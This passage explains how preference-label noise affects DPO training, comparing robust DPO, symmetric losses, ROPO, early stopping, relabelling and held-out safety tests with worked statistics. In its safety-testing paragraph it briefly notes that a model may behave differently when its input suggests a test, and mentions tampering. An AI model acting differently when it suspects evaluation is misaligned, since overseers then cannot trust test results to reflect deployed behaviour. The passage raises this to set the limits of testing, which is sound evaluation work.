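Robust DPO needs the flip rate, which developers rarely know. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most annotation noise between 5% and 20%, below the working figure of 25% for HH-RLHF. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tuned the assumed flip rate, ε, and got their best results on HH-RLHF with 0.1. At that value, robust DPO outperformed ordinary DPO for both models they tried, but 0.1 is probably not the dataset's real flip rate.

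Setting ε too high can do damage. In the example with a 90% preference for A and 20% flips, assuming a 30% flip rate would push A's lead up without limit, even though one in ten competent judges prefers the other response.

Some losses avoid the problem. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses losses for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is always the same constant, C. The expected loss under random flips is then

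(1 − ε) · ℓ(z) + ε · ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(z) + εC.

ROPO's loss includes an extra term, σ(−z), where z is the margin by which the model favors the response labeled as preferred. If labels are flipped at random with probability ε, the expected value of this term has its minimum in the same place as it would with clean labels, for any ε below one half. The developer therefore doesn't need to know ε.

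Correcting the loss may also reduce the need to stop early. Robust DPO adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to the gradient weight that ordinary DPO gives each pair, which is 1/3 at ε = 0.2. Because this constant is equal for all pairs and never shrinks, it continues the kind of update made at the first step, when clean pairs outweigh flipped ones.

In the simple model with one shared feature, robust DPO can keep the model from memorizing flipped labels at all. With ε = 0.2 and private features ten times as strong as the shared one, it never fits the flipped labels if more than about 830 pairs share a preference, however long training lasts. If between about 170 and 830 pairs share it, the model predicts the true labels at first and fits the flipped ones later, so early stopping could still help with these less common preferences. Real networks are far more complicated, so these numbers only illustrate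 where the two methods might complement each other.

### Relabelling, safety tests and what stopping adds

None of these losses can correct systematic flips when most labels are wrong. Relabelling a sample can find these flips and estimate the flip rate that robust DPO needs. If 25% of labels are wrong, a random sample of 300 pairs will usually estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points. Sampling each sensitive topic separately requires more relabelling but can reveal topics where most labels are wrong.

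Safety tests on held-out prompts measure behaviour directly, so they can detect harm from random flips, systematic flips, tampering or overoptimization. If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of similar prompts. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts, or to a model that behaves differently when its input suggests a test.

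Early stopping gives the developer more checkpoints to test. If the final model fails, an earlier one may pass, and the developer can easily go back to it. But, as with win rates, each extra checkpoint is another chance to do well by luck. A checkpoint that fails on 1% of prompts still has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. If ten such checkpoints had independent results, the chance of at least one passing would be about 40%. The final test therefore needs fresh prompts here too.
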